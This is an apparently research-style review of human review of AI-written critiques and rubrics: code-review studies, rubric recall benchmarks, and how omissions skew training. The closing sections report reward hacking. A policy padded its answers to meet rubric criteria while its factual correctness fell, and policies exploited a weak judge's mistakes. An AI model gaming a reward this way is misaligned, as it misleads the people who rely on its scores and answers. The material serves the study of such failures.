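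As in the summary experiment, help from a model can raise the number of false alarms while barely changing their share. In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025), people wrote small tests to expose defects in a program. Those who had help from a language model wrote 5.1 false-positive tests on average, compared with 2.7 for those who didn't. But the assisted group wrote more than twice as many tests in total, so its share of false positives was no higher.

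In two experiments on text, people and models together did better than the model alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a fact-checking study from Google DeepMind, an AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the average person. The researchers kept the checker's verdict when it was confident and gave people the other 280 of 1,918 statements. On those, the checker was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of unassisted people was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's answers for those statements raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when they could see the evidence the checker had found.

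Practice probably explains some of that last gain, because the people who saw the evidence took part later and some had done the task before. In a further round, unassisted people had improved enough to bring the combined accuracy to 90.3%. Evidence no longer helped them measurably, and seeing the checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Assistance that helps reviewers at first can therefore become harmful as they improve.

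In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people judged an AI system's critiques of its own answers. On maths questions from China's university entrance exam, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 46.1% correctly. Its critiques were right about 47.7% of the time, and people judging those critiques were right 56.3% of the time. People answering the questions alone did worse than the model, so the combination did better than either one separately. But both of these tasks involve judging something already written, so neither measures whether people notice a problem that the model left out.

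### Stronger critics in everyday code review

By 2026, AI critics could find most of the bugs in some demanding tests. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for the best model five months earlier. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on private company code, where understanding a bug more often required knowing the rest of the project.

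The bugs came from two sources. The best AI reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change went in, so it missed about a fifth of them. It also found 64.2% of the bugs that people discovered only afterwards, most of which had presumably got past a human review. People and strong AI critics therefore miss different bugs, and combining lists they make separately should catch more bugs than either list alone. These figures are little help in predicting what happens when the person starts from the critic's list. For controlled evidence on that question, Yang and colleagues still cite the GPT-4 experiment by Tufano and colleagues.

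Different critics also miss different errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Neither Litvak nor Yang and colleagues counted false alarms, so a critic could have done well in these tests while making many useless comments.

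OpenAI has moved the other way in its deployed reviewer, accepting slightly lower recall so that developers will trust the comments. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give this rule for the value of a comment:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real bug early saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 50% chance of being correct saves 30 − 5 − 10 = 15 minutes on average. One with a 20% chance loses 9 minutes (12 − 5 − 16 = −9), so the critic should leave it out. This makes sense for busy programmers, but it means that a review with no comments can reflect either a clean result or a doubtful finding the critic left out. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.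 They prefer an oversensitive critic when its job is to check a model's work during training.

Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of this reviewer's comments. Adoption was much lower in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), a study of 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people, and at least 85% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended after its first comment. The two studies count different things, and the second covers many products. Adoption also doesn't establish whether a suggestion was right. Still, programmers seem to have left a large part of the AI reviewers' feedback unused.

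The experience of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, shows how much filtering matters. By February 2026, its developers had fixed more than 100 problems found by AI tools, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), although maintainer Daniel Stenberg said that a person still had to filter and assess the findings. Over roughly the same period, outsiders sent curl so many AI-generated security reports that fewer than 5% of submissions were real, and the project closed the scheme that paid for them. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), which describes the closure, also reports a false alarm from its own research. More than 80 AI agents, some instructed to argue against the finding, agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a serious flaw, but the researchers ran a single test and found that the flaw did not exist.

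## Which of these results carry over to reviewing a rubric?

In the critique research, the pre-filled form in the CriticGPT experiment most closely resembles sign-off. Like the contractors who used that form, an expert reviewing a draft rubric can keep, delete, edit or add items. If experts use these options as the contractors did, they will delete some bad criteria and add few good ones, so sign-off will raise precision and do little for recall.

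The argument for this prediction goes as follows:

1. Reviewing a draft rubric is much the same job as reviewing code on a form that already contains a critic's comments.
2. People who reviewed code this way often deleted comments but seldom added any.
3. They did so because checking an item on a list is easier than thinking of one that isn't there.
4. This is as true of rubrics as it is of code reviews.

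McAleese and colleagues recorded what the contractors did with the form, so the contractors' behavior is in little doubt. The explanation for that behavior and the comparison with rubrics need more support.

### How the two jobs line up

| Reviewing code with a critic's comments | Reviewing a draft rubric |
|---|---|
| A comment from the critic | A criterion in the draft |
| A hallucinated flaw or a nitpick | A spurious criterion |
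| A bug the critic missed | An omission |
| Deleting a bad comment raises precision | Deleting a spurious criterion raises precision |
| Adding a missed bug raises recall | Adding a missing criterion raises recall |

An expert reviewing a draft rubric can also be compared to an unassisted reviewer, because she is looking for faults in model-written work without a list of what is wrong with it. Unassisted labelers in the summary experiment found only 27% of the planted flaws. This comparison also suggests that experts will leave many omissions in place, but it points to a remedy, which is to give them a model-written critique along with the draft.

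Even the expected gain in precision depends on reviewers being willing to delete items. The contractors in the CriticGPT experiment often did so, but the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment kept about four-fifths of the issues in GPT-4's reviews. McAleese and colleagues also worried that contractors would struggle to judge critiques that made obscure claims. A spurious criterion can also be hard to reject because it may well be true. Ibuprofen does block an enzyme, so to delete that item from the warfarin rubric, the doctor has to decide that the person asking doesn't need to know it.

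### Why checking is easier than thinking of something new

Saunders and colleagues give the example of a bug, which is easier to verify than to find. A programmer can verify a bug by looking at one place in the code and answering one question, but to find it she has to read the whole program without knowing what she is looking for. They compare this with the distinction in computer science between checking a proposed solution and producing one. A sudoku, for example, can take an hour to solve, but the completed grid takes a minute to check.

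They also note that checking is not always easier, since a critique of a plan to deal with climate change might raise economic questions as difficult as the plan. Most rubric criteria are easier to check. A doctor can decide in seconds whether an answer about warfarin should list the signs of serious bleeding, though she might need to consult the literature if a criterion specifies a dose.

The most direct evidence about lists comes from research on personal decisions. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to write down everything that had mattered to them in choosing a business school. The students then saw a master list of 28 possible objectives, ticked the relevant ones and marked those they had already written down. On average they ticked 13.6 objectives, of which they had written down 6.0 and missed 7.6.

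More time did not solve the problem. In another experiment, students looking for summer internships had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through. They came up with an average of 6.8 objectives and later recognised another 7.9. They rated the forgotten objectives nearly as important as the ones they had thought of, with averages of 6.8 and 7.4 out of 9.

Ticking a box takes little effort, so people might tick too many. As a partial check, the importance ratings included a made-up objective, which scored only 2.9. That result is reassuring, but it comes from a single item. A draft rubric may contain many criteria that are plausible but spurious, and an expert could accept some of them as easily as she recognises good ones.

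*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* reports a similar advantage for people who checked each other's work. On maths questions, people answering from scratch were right 66% of the time. Accuracy rose to 83% for people who first saw two other answers, and to 91% for those who also saw two critiques of those answers. Much of the improvement came from combining several people's work. When the researchers used majority votes to compare groups at about the same total effort, the figures were 82%, 87% and 91%. On an English reading test, the same comparison gave 56%, 61% and 61%.

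These were multiple-choice questions, so the right answer was always among the options. The results therefore support the idea that people are good at judging what they can see, which is the part of sign-off that affects precision. They don't show whether someone would notice if the right answer were missing.

### Where a rubric differs from code

Contractors who reviewed code could read and run it, so a careful contractor who read every line would have looked at the bug even if the critic had missed it. An expert reviewing a rubric may have only the task and the draft, and rereading the draft won't help her much in finding a missing criterion. The rate at which she adds missing criteria should therefore be lower than the code results would suggest. The difference is smaller in projects such as XpertBench, where the reviewer may have written a reference answer, or PPT-EVAL, where reviewers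 tried out the rubric.

CriticGPT attached its comments to quoted passages, so each comment directed the contractor to a particular place. An omission from a summary can also be located, in the source text. When Saunders and colleagues collected quotations to support critiques, labelers who said that a summary had left something out had to highlight the missing information in the source. A missing criterion in a rubric is harder to locate because there is usually no source text that lists everything a good answer needs. The closest equivalent in code may be a bug spread across many lines, which McAleese and colleagues say they did not investigate.

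People are poor at noticing this sort of gap. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied how people judge a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The diagram had branches for causes such as a weak battery or a faulty fuel system, and one for "all other problems". When causes were left out, people should have put more of the blame on "all other problems", but they were quite insensitive to what was missing. An expert who reads a tidy list of twenty criteria might also get the false impression that it is complete.

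Many rubric reviewers are doctors, lawyers or other specialists, and their expertise should help them both reject bad criteria and add good ones. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the code results carry over. But the contractors' main weakness seems to have been that they wrote short reviews, not that they lacked knowledge, and specialists can also write short reviews.

The garage mechanics in *Fault Trees* were also insensitive to the missing causes, despite their experience. But in a later experiment, reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased by what the diagram left out, although they still didn't fully allow for it.

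Specialists' own lists may also be less complete than they would expect. Bond and colleagues describe hour-long interviews with 12 executives at a software company about what the company should aim to achieve. The interviewer prompted them with categories and let them revise their lists afterwards. Together they named 39 objectives, which the group agreed represented the company's aims, but on average each executive had named only 36% of them. The true figure could be lower, because the combined list would leave out any objective that all 12 forgot.

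McAleese and colleagues chose code partly because it is less subjective than open-ended conversation. Even with code, contractors agreed much more often about whether a critique had found a specified bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick. Deciding whether a rubric needs another criterion is more like judging comprehensiveness, and may have no single right answer. For example, two good doctors could disagree about whether an answer to the ladder question must warn about regular use of paracetamol.

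This makes the effect of sign-off harder to predict. An expert who isn't sure might keep a doubtful criterion and withhold a doubtful suggestion, leaving the draft largely unchanged. But Saunders and colleagues point out that on subjective tasks a strong critic could let people choose the criticisms they care about without finding them all. A long draft could let an expert choose criteria in the same way. Disagreement also affects any measurement of recall, because the list of needed criteria depends on who draws it up.

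A contractor's code review concerns one answer, but a rubric applies to every answer the policy writes to that task. Saunders and colleagues note that random mistakes from occasional carelessness matter less as the data grows, because they tend to average out. An omission from a rubric does not average out, because the judge model uses the same incomplete list each time.

A drafting model might also leave the same kind of criterion out of thousands of rubrics, as CriticGPT learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs it mostly trained on. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could consistently bias people's judgments in this way, which could harm training. This makes each omission an expert fills more valuable and justifies spending longer on a rubric than on a single answer, though it doesn't change how many omissions she will notice.

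### How many criteria does the expert have to add?

The effect of a review on recall depends on a few quantities. Let m be the draft's recall and a the expert's add rate. Let e be the share of the needed criteria in the draft that she deletes by mistake. The draft starts with a share m of everything the task needs, and m(1 − e) survives her deletions. It lacks a share 1 − m, and she fills a fraction a of that. So

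recall after review = m(1 − e) + (1 − m)a

Spurious criteria do not appear in the formula, because deleting them changes only precision.

Now let h be the recall of the rubric that the same expert would write alone. If she makes no mistaken deletions, so that e = 0, the reviewed rubric is more complete than her own only if m + (1 − m)a is greater than h. Rearranging gives

a > (h − m) / (1 − m)

The numerator is how much more complete the expert's own rubric would be than the draft, and the denominator is the share of needed criteria that the draft lacks. If the draft is at least as complete as the expert's own, the numerator is zero or negative, and a single good addition is enough for amplification.

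The following example is invented. A task needs 20 criteria. The draft has 10 of them and 10 spurious ones, so m is 0.50. An expert working alone would list 12 of the needed criteria, so h is 0.60. Seven of her 12 are in the draft and five are not. She would have to add more than

(0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20

of the draft's ten omissions, or more than two, for the reviewed rubric to be more complete than her own. The table assumes that she writes no spurious criteria herself and that, when reviewing, she deletes all ten in the draft.

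| Rubric | Needed criteria included | Add rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 10 | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Expert working alone | 12 | | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Expert only prunes the draft | 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Expert prunes and adds 2 | 12 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Expert prunes and adds 5 | 15 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The expert who only prunes removes half of the draft but, like the doctor who only tidied the warfarin rubric, ends up with a less complete rubric than she would have written alone. The expert who adds two criteria has the same recall as she would have had alone, but her rubric includes three criteria from the draft that she wouldn't have thought of and lacks three that she would have. She has to add five for the rubric to contain everything that either she or the model could have supplied.

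All three reviewed rubrics have perfect precision, so a second reviewer who checked each listed criterion, as in XpertBench, could approve all of them. That reviewer could miss that one rubric covers half of what the task needs and another covers three-quarters.

Mistaken deletions can quickly undo the benefit. If the expert adds five needed criteria but wrongly deletes three of the draft's ten good ones, she ends up with 12 good criteria and a recall of 0.60. She improves on the draft only if she adds more needed criteria than she removes, or (1 − m)a > me. Because additions and deletions can offset each other, we can't infer the contractors' add rate from the CriticGPT ratings, which were about the same for assisted contractors and the critic alone.

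The experiment by Tufano and colleagues allows a rough estimate of both the threshold and the add rate. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and the typical developer working alone found 50%, so the threshold is (0.50 − 0.42) / 0.58, or about 0.14. Developers who started from GPT-4's review also typically ended up with 50%, which implies an add rate of about 0.14 if they deleted nothing important. These estimates mix averages with medians and come from a small experiment, so the true add rate could be quite different. The problems GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find.

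Drafts have probably improved a lot since then, which helps the final rubric but leaves the expert less to add. Suppose the draft in the example had 16 of the 20 needed criteria instead of 10. An expert with an add rate of 0.5 would add two criteria instead of five, and recall would rise from 0.80 to 0.90. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* offers weak evidence of this. On an English test, people who compared two answers from a small model scored 7 percentage points higher than the model, but with a larger model they scored only 1.6 points higher. But the test had 64 questions, so 1.6 points is one question, and on maths the advantage barely shrank.

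### The best case for each reading

The best case for amplification is that a draft gives the expert things she would have forgotten, without taking away what she already knows. The business students recognised more objectives than they had thought of, and an expert could gain a good deal just by reading a decent list and keeping what is right. If she still includes everything she would have listed alone, and deletes nothing important, the reviewed rubric combines both lists. It is then at least as complete as either one, and more complete than both if each has something the other lacks.

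The critique experiments give some support for this. Assisted labelers still wrote some critiques of their own, and they found more planted flaws than unassisted labelers did. In Yang and colleagues' tests, strong AI reviewers and people missed different bugs. Rubric reviewers also have advantages that the contractors lacked, such as specialist training and, in some projects, a reference answer they wrote themselves.

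The result with the strongest case for carrying over to certification is that people shown a model's list often leave out points they would have listed alone. In both the summary experiment and the GPT-4 code reviews, they contributed far fewer points of their own. Some of the omitted points would have duplicated the list, but probably not all. An expert reviewing a rubric has even less to prompt her, because nothing in the draft marks where a criterion is missing. She may also be unable to add one if the form only lets her vote.

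So the disagreement is mainly about whether an expert who reviews a draft still contributes the criteria she would have produced without it. The answer may depend heavily on what the team asks her to do. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, had 295 MBA students list their objectives for an internship and then try to extend the list. The students wrote 6.4 objectives on average at first. One group was then simply asked to review the list and add anything missing. Only 20% of them added anything, and the group added an average of 0.55 objectives per student.

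Another group first read that people usually list fewer than half of their important objectives, and that most can think of more with a little effort. In this group, 88% added at least one objective, and the group's average was 2.77 new objectives. Students who read the same warning and were told to add at least nine added an average of 4.87. The extra objectives were about as important to the students as their original ones.

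These students were extending their own lists, not a model's, and they were experts only in what they themselves wanted. As a rough estimate, if each was missing about eight objectives, like the internship students in the 2008 research, the add rate was about 0.07 with the simple request and about 0.35 with the warning. Both figures may be somewhat high, because some additions could have repeated each other. In the 20-criterion example, the expert needs an add rate above 0.20 to beat her own unassisted work. The simple request would fall well short of that, but the warning would probably be enough.

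## What do model-written rubrics miss, and what does an omission cost?

Model-written rubrics usually lack 40% to 75% of the criteria found in human rubrics for the same tasks. Some of that gap comes from how researchers count, but model-written rubrics do seem to miss certain kinds of criteria, including some very important ones. Omissions can do harm in training because the policy learns to sacrifice qualities the rubric leaves out to do better on those it lists.

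### How much of a human rubric does a draft recover?

The most detailed comparison comes from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*. They took 1,147 requests from existing datasets, mostly chat, coding and science questions. Each came with two answers and a record of which one people preferred. Two annotators separately wrote a rubric for each request without seeing either answer, and a senior reviewer kept the criteria they agreed on. Most of the finished rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria.

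The team then ran five published methods for generating rubrics and counted how many of the human criteria each one recovered.

| Method | Criteria per draft | Human criteria recovered | Draft criteria matching no human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |

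The longer drafts recovered more, but even those with about 15 criteria covered only around half of a human list of about five. CheckEval did best, and Zhang and colleagues think this is because it starts from broad criteria that people chose. If so, the best result in the table depended partly on human help.

To test whether the missing criteria matter, they also had judge models choose the better of the two answers. GPT-5.1's choices matched people's preferences 51.5% of the time with no rubric, 54.6% with a rubric it had written itself and 82.9% with the human one. Guessing would score 50%. Across seven models, agreement was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with the human rubric than with the model's own. All seven did at least slightly better with their own rubric than with none, although Chen and colleagues warn in their survey that poor rubrics can do active harm.

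Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 75.4% of the time with two criteria picked at random from the human rubric, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric it wrote itself. Sampling more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini's stayed at around 57%. Having the model refine its rubric changed accuracy by one percentage point or less. A model that consistently overlooks a requirement will probably overlook it in the next draft too.

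Like the judge models, people did worse with model-written rubrics. Two annotators chose between the answers for 100 of the requests and were right 92% of the time with human rubrics, but only 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. Both were experienced evaluators, so models' mistakes in applying rubrics don't fully explain the problem. People who judge answers strictly by a draft rubric can miss what it omits.

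### What the drafts leave out

In one example, a user asked for Java code that would convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB's query language and "handle all the cases", which is not realistic. The human rubric required an answer to admit that it couldn't cover every case, say which queries it supported and write code for those. The model-written rubric treated "all the cases" as a requirement, and also demanded particular software libraries that the user had not mentioned. One answer converted some queries but claimed to handle everything. The other said that the full task was infeasible and offered a limited version. The human rubric favored the honest answer, and the model-written rubric favored the other.

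The example may be less clear-cut than it looks. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues discuss what seems to be the same pair of answers, and there the code that compiles has only comments where the conversion should be. An honest answer can still be poor programming, but the draft would have marked down a good, honest answer for the same reason.

Another user asked what 120,000 in savings would grow to over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate. The model-written draft checked the arithmetic, so an answer that guessed 3% scored higher than one that asked. In a third example, a user requested a fetishistic description of a real singer. The human rubric required a refusal, but the draft required the details.

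In all three examples, the draft rubric lists what a completed request should contain but has no criterion for whether to carry it out as asked. The researchers chose these examples, but their results on safety requests fit the same pattern. Gemini 3 Flash, using OpenRubric's method, chose correctly on 25.3% of safety pairs with generated rubrics and 91.3% with human ones. Only about 80 pairs concern safety, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

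*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared medical rubrics written by a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, with those that physicians wrote for HealthBench. By one measure, the model's rubrics missed 56% of the physicians' criteria. When the model first saw physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions, it missed 41% but repeated itself more.

One HealthBench question came from someone in labor at a small rural health post with no surgery unit, asking what to do about complications. The model's draft rubric sensibly included a quick transfer to a better-equipped hospital and a list of danger signs. The physicians were more specific than anything in the draft. They also wanted the answer to say what to do while waiting. For example, if the umbilical cord slips out before the baby, the mother should raise her hips and not push the cord back in. They deducted points for suggesting maneuvers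 that a woman in labor could not perform on herself.

The draft rubric also had a basic scoring error. Five of its ten criteria describe something a good answer does, such as "does not downplay the urgency", but carry negative points. If the rubric were applied literally, an answer that did everything right would score zero, gaining 17 points and losing 17. This kind of mistake probably helps explain why physicians' own answers averaged −0.035 when scored with the model's drafts and 0.366 with the physicians' rubrics. An expert reading the draft could easily spot the misplaced minus signs, but she would notice that it omits the umbilical cord only if she thought of the cord herself.

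### How far can these comparisons be trusted?

The share of criteria a draft misses depends heavily on what counts as a match. Zhang and colleagues used a strict rule: two criteria match only if essentially the same answers would pass and fail each one. Under this rule, a draft criterion requiring only rest breaks does not match a human criterion requiring "accessible routes and rest breaks". The model that applied the rule agreed with human annotators on 79% of a sample of 200 criteria, so it made a fair number of mistakes.

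Dhole and Agichtein instead scored how similar two criteria were and counted anything below a threshold as a miss. At a threshold of 0.2, the drafts written with help from similar rubrics missed 41% of the physicians' criteria, compared with 2.4% at a threshold of 0.1. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) lists another rule, which requires a similarity above 0.7 on a different scale and deliberately avoids using a language model as the matcher. None of these percentages can be taken as a draft's true recall, though comparisons between drafts under the same rule are more informative.

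A draft criterion that matches nothing in the human rubric may still be valid. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched share a "hallucination rate", which seems too harsh given their own data. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary each criterion was on a scale from 1 to 5. It gave the lowest rating, meaning irrelevant or invented, to 17.9% of model-written criteria and 10.1% of human ones. Even if all of those model-written criteria were unmatched, they would make up at most about a third of the 54% to 76% that matched nothing. The share of spurious criteria is probably higher than 17.9%, because the scale also had a rating for tangential criteria and the paper doesn't report how many got it, but it is still likely to be well below the unmatched share.

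If many of the unmatched criteria are valid, the human rubrics must be missing some valid criteria too. Zhang and colleagues say their rubrics were never meant to be exhaustive. The senior reviewer also dropped anything on which the two annotators disagreed, which could have included valid criteria that only one of them thought of.

Expert-written rubrics can have faults too. The physicians' rubric for the woman in labor awards 7 points for saying that light pressure may help a slow labor progress, but deducts 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. Several of its other criteria, about arranging transport, are nearly the same. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics tended to give more weight to less essential criteria. A panel of AI-simulated experts judged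 which criteria were essential, though, and may have been wrong about some of these rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues reviewed many expert rubrics to find ones to compare their drafts with, and excluded many datasets to keep the quality high.

So the recall figures measure agreement with what one group of people thought mattered. They are more convincing alongside the test of choosing between answers, where both people and models picked the preferred answer much more often with human rubrics than with model-written ones. However, the team chose hard pairs for that test. They kept pairs in which, for example, the worse answer was more polished or at least 1.5 times as long, or in which judge models had made several reasoning errors. The pairs were so misleading that DeepSeek-v3.2 chose correctly only 38.8% of the time without a rubric, which is worse than guessing. The gap between human and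 model-written rubrics is probably smaller on ordinary requests.

Better models may also have narrowed the gap, though the evidence is mixed. Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest gap, at 22 points, but GPT-5.1 had one of the largest, at 28, slightly more than GPT-4o-mini. All the models tested are now well behind the best. The prompts were also simple, and none gave the drafting model a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues found that a reference answer helped, and XpertBench provides one.

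### Evidence that drafts are better than this

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) reports a more favorable result using a framework called GER-Eval. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, wrote criteria for dialogue, summaries and general chat. For dialogue and chat, 60% to 100% of each model's distinct criteria matched a human one. The match was less consistent for summaries.

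This evidence is weaker than it seems. The models wrote five to eight broad criteria for a whole dataset, such as "coherence" or "relevance", which are much easier to match than a specific requirement about an umbilical cord. The percentages also measure the share of the model's criteria that match human ones, which is closer to precision than to recall, so a model could score 100% with a single matching criterion.

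The same study suggests that a model can score consistently using criteria that other models apply very differently. When GPT-4o scored biomedical summaries using its own criteria, its scores agreed 92% of the time whether or not it had seen scored examples. But when several other models applied GPT-4o's criteria to the same summaries, their agreement was only 0 to 0.19, depending on the criterion, on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was much higher for dialogue, reaching 0.73 to 0.81 for criteria written by Llama.

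Chen and colleagues conclude that generating a rubric once and applying it with any model is methodologically flawed. That seems too strong for dialogue, where the criteria carried over fairly well. Model-written criteria also don't entirely explain the trouble with biomedical summaries. When models applied human-written criteria to those summaries, their scores correlated at most 0.30 with people's scores. Broad words like "accuracy" may need more explanation whether a person or a model writes them.

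The main lesson for a team reviewing drafts is that a model's consistent use of its own rubric doesn't show that the rubric is complete. Measurement researchers call scoring reliable if repeating it gives similar results, as a bathroom scale does even when it is always five kilos off. Completeness is part of validity, which means that the scores reflect what they are supposed to.

The distinction matters for a July 2026 paper by Hong and colleagues, *Can LLMs write reliable rubrics?*, which examines rubrics for reproducing experiments. Aich and colleagues place it among recent studies of rubric quality that, in their view, show rubrics giving reliable but invalid measurements. Reproducing a published experiment is also an unusually easy task for a model to draft a rubric for, because the published paper describes much of what a successful attempt has to include, while a model drafting a rubric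 for a doctor's answer to a worried patient has no such source.

### Which faults can a reviewer see?

Aich and colleagues sorted rubric faults into nine types, a taxonomy they call RIFT. They developed it from 255 expert comments on 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. The table groups the types by where a reviewer would have to look to find them, which differs from the researchers' own arrangement.

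| Where the fault shows | Types of fault |
|---|---|
| In a single criterion | Vague or subjective wording; a fact to check with no reference for checking it; several requirements in one; a demand stricter than the task's; the wrong objective |
| Across the listed criteria | Duplicates; weights that don't reflect importance; a top score available through padding |
| Nowhere in the rubric | A missing criterion |

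A careful reader of the draft can find all of these except the missing criterion, though not always easily.

Rating a rubric by the average quality of its criteria can fail to reveal that many are missing. In one experiment, the team took 60 expert-written rubrics and damaged them in controlled ways, including by deleting half the criteria. They then computed 17 measures of quality, including how essential the simulated experts considered the criteria on average. This average collapsed when the team replaced criteria with easily gamed ones, but stayed about the same when they deleted half the criteria, because the remaining ones were as good as before.

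The researchers also showed damaged and undamaged rubrics to Claude Opus 4.8 and asked which type of fault, if any, each one had. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A simple statistical classifier using the 17 measures identified the type of damage 75% of the time. But the classifier relied on comparing each damaged rubric with its original, and someone reviewing a new draft has no complete original.

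### Why training exploits an omission

A gap in a rubric can produce a misleading score when the rubric is used only to compare finished models. When the rubric is used in training, the gap also changes the model. Training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average for its question and less likely if it scores below. Anything the rubric doesn't mention has no direct effect on the score, so an answer that handles it badly is as likely to be reinforced as one that handles it well.

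For the question from the person on warfarin who fell off a ladder, the draft rubric lacked a criterion about a blow to the head and included a spurious one about naming an enzyme. The policy might write three answers that all advise against ibuprofen, explain the risk of bleeding, suggest paracetamol and recommend seeing a doctor or pharmacist. One adds nothing else, one also asks about a blow to the head, and one also names the enzyme.

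| Answer | Draft rubric | Enzyme criterion deleted | Head-injury criterion also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops there | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Asks about a blow to the head | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Names the enzyme | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

Under the draft rubric, the average score is 0.73. The answer that asks about the head injury scores below average, so training makes that answer less likely, and the policy learns to name enzymes. If an expert only deletes the enzyme criterion, all three answers tie, so training no longer discourages asking about the head injury but doesn't encourage it either. The safest answer scores highest only after she adds the missing criterion, here with a weight of 5.

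How much harm an omission does therefore depends on what the policy would do anyway. If it already asks about head injuries, and asking doesn't interfere with meeting the listed criteria, it may well keep asking. Many training methods also include a small penalty for moving too far from the original model, which helps preserve behavior that the rubric doesn't mention. An omission does more harm when meeting the missing requirement would leave less room in the answer for the listed ones. It probably does the most harm when breaking the missing requirement earns points, as when a rubric rewards answers for covering many facts but has no criterion against factual errors.

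### What happened when a model trained on incomplete rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by researchers at Scale AI, tested how this works in practice. Reward hacking means raising the score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. The team trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric.

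A policy can exploit a judge's mistakes as well as a rubric's gaps, so the researchers tried to separate the two. They trained policies with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked both judges against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Early in training on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak judge newly credited, weighted by importance. That share rose to 65% by the end. The stronger judge removed much of this problem, with a rejection rate that stayed between 15% and 21%.

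Using the stronger judge did not remove the problem with the rubrics. The researchers compared the answers of the medical model trained with that judge to those of the original model, before that training. A panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it compared the answers without a rubric. A majority of the panel chose a winner both ways on 432 questions. On 304 of these, it chose the trained model with the rubrics and the original without them.

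The panel's ratings without a rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 (rounded) |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

These changes fit what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the policy met more of the criteria for including things (from 28% to 43% by weight) but did slightly worse on the others. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Conciseness, which conflicts directly with adding material, fell the most. Safety fell very little,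 perhaps because the rubrics rewarded safety disclaimers.

When the policy's answers to a question met more of the criteria for what to include, they also made more factual claims and more incorrect ones. The proportion of incorrect claims hardly changed, so the policy doesn't seem to have become more careless with each fact. Similarly, in the critique experiments, longer lists of flaws contained more false ones, but at about the same rate. The number of errors may matter more to a patient than the rate, because one wrong claim about a drug can do harm even if the rest are correct.

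These results call for caution, partly because the rubric-free judges were AI models rather than people. Their instructions told them to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long answer with several mistakes below a short accurate one. That is reasonable for medical advice, but it favors the original model's shorter answers. The team also ran each setup only once, and the link between the rubrics' contents and the longer answers is a correlation. Finally, a 7-billion-parameter model makes many mistakes when it writes more, and a stronger policy might add mostly correct material.

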